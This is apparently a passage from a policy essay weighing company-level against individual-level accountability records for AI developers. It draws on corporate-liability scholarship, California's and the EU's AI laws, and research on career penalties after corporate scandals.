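Some legal scholars think the law already pays too much attention to people. Fanto (2009), in *Recognizing the "Bad Barrel" in Public Business Firms*, argues that courts and regulators usually punish individuals and neglect the group that influenced them. In his view, this is unfair to the individuals, who are punished partly for other people's failings, and it leaves in place the practices that may cause the next offence. Fanto accepts that punishing a company can be unfair too. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction over the Enron scandal, and many employees who had done nothing wrong suffered. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

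Hill and Shapira agree that prosecuting individuals has limited value when the culture is at fault. Prosecution can deter an executive from insider trading, which is a deliberate act for personal gain, but it is less likely to deter employees who think they are helping the company. The judge who jailed a Volkswagen engineer over the diesel fraud said the engineer had been "too loyal" to the firm. Prosecutors also struggle to prove what anyone at the top of a large company knew, because knowledge is spread among so many people.

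Punishing the company doesn't solve the problem either. Outsiders cannot easily measure a company's culture, so prosecutors tend to look for visible signs such as a written policy or a compliance department, and companies learn to supply them. Wells Fargo had an ethics program and a whistleblower hotline while its staff were opening accounts without customers' permission. A register that gave AI developers credit for publishing safety policies could have the same flaw.

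Hill and Shapira therefore favor a third approach, in which shareholders sue directors for failing to oversee the company. In American cases the shareholders must prove bad faith, which they can do by showing that the directors had no system for learning about serious risks, ignored clear warnings, or knowingly approved a business plan that put profit before the law. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware court saw no sign that the board had received safety warnings and treated that as evidence against the directors. The case settled for about $240 million.

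Under the rule on warnings, a company's past violations put its current directors on notice, including those who joined later. Directors then have a personal duty to act and risk liability if they do nothing. A new director of an AI developer with a history of late safety reports, for example, could not simply blame the previous board.

However, such lawsuits don't reliably protect the public. The standard of proof is high, and shareholders may not want to sue if the misconduct made them money. Changes to Delaware law in March 2025 also restricted shareholders' access to internal documents. Australia relies more on a public regulator to bring such cases, but that doesn't guarantee success against a whole board. In March 2026 a court there found that two senior executives of the Star casino company had breached their duty of care over criminal activity at the casino, but it dismissed the case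 against seven non-executive directors.

### Where AI laws place the duty

The main AI laws in California and the European Union place their duties on companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the developer for each violation. The law does not require the company to name an executive who is personally responsible.

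The law does make it harder for a company's leaders to claim they didn't know about a danger. A large developer must let employees report dangers anonymously and share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An earlier California bill would have gone further by requiring a senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The EU's AI Act also regulates the "provider" of a model, which in practice means the company. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law is closer to the British approach. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assign responsibility for severe risks to particular members of management, although any fine still falls on the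 company.

Official records under these laws will therefore mostly describe companies. If an executive leaves a developer that has paid several fines and starts a new one, the new company's record will show no fines. Anyone who wants to track the executive's record will have to work out who was in charge when each violation happened.

### What happens to people linked to a scandal

Employers already keep informal records on people, and these can hurt people who did nothing wrong. *Researchers look at who's to blame for financial fraud* (Sharp, 2023) describes a study of finance chiefs at companies that committed accounting fraud, using cases from 2005 to 2014. In about a third of the cases, investigators did not implicate the finance chief, and some of these finance chiefs had exposed the fraud themselves. The finance chiefs who were not implicated still left their jobs more often than those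 at similar companies, and they found it harder to get new ones once the fraud became public.

The researchers could not tell which of these finance chiefs were innocent and which had escaped blame, so some may have deserved the penalty. *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?* (Serafeim and Groysberg, 2017) found that people who had left a company years before its misconduct also earned less afterwards. Guilt is a less convincing explanation for their lower pay. The penalty was larger when the person was senior, when their job had been close to the misconduct, or when the misconduct was recent.

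An employer might defend this penalty by saying that a bad culture takes years to develop and that former staff may have picked up its habits. The studies of finance chiefs and former staff both concern financial misconduct, and the penalty may be smaller in AI because experienced researchers are scarce there. But if AI employers also penalize former staff, careful people have a reason to avoid developers with poor safety records, which may need them most.

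The penalty can also discourage honesty. Researchers studied executives and directors who joined companies after those companies had stopped secretly backdating stock options. These newcomers' careers suffered more if the company corrected its old accounts than if it kept silent despite strong evidence of backdating. A new chief executive who finds that their AI company misreported past safety tests might therefore keep quiet to protect their own career.

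A formal record of who made each decision could make some of this fairer. An employer who knows only that an applicant worked at a disgraced company may assume the worst, and such a record would clear most of the staff. But it would have to be accurate, and companies have an interest in whom it blames. Boards of founder-led companies seem to sacrifice finance chiefs to protect founders, as Leone and Liu suspected.

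Dismissals would be a particularly bad measure. A register that counted them would list the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, although they dispute the company's reasons, but not the executives who fired them. A fairer register would cover only people with authority over the decision in question, and would record whether each lapse had been admitted, proved or alleged.

Even an accurate entry is a weak basis for excluding someone, since nearly all brokers with a misconduct record commit no new offence in a typical year. An entry can justify closer supervision or more questions at an interview, but rarely a lifetime ban.

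### What company records miss

Records that cover only companies avoid most of these harms, but they let people start over elsewhere. Albert Dunlap could leave Nitec off his employment history and still be hired. Court records set out the accusations against him there, but recruiters had no register to point them to the case. Even where a register exists, as it does for brokers, many people with public records of misconduct still find new jobs in the industry.

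The gap is wider in AI because senior staff often leave to found their own companies. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had no company records when they started, although their founders had held senior posts at OpenAI. An investor who looked only at company records would have found nothing for or against these founders.

A single register could fill the gap. Each entry could give the company, the date, the exact wording of the promise at the time, the executive who had authority over it, and the company's reply. The entry would stay on the company's record after the executive left, and a future employer could also find it under the executive's name. If enough leaders changed companies, researchers could use the same entries to estimate a person share for AI developers instead of relying on the one for brokers.
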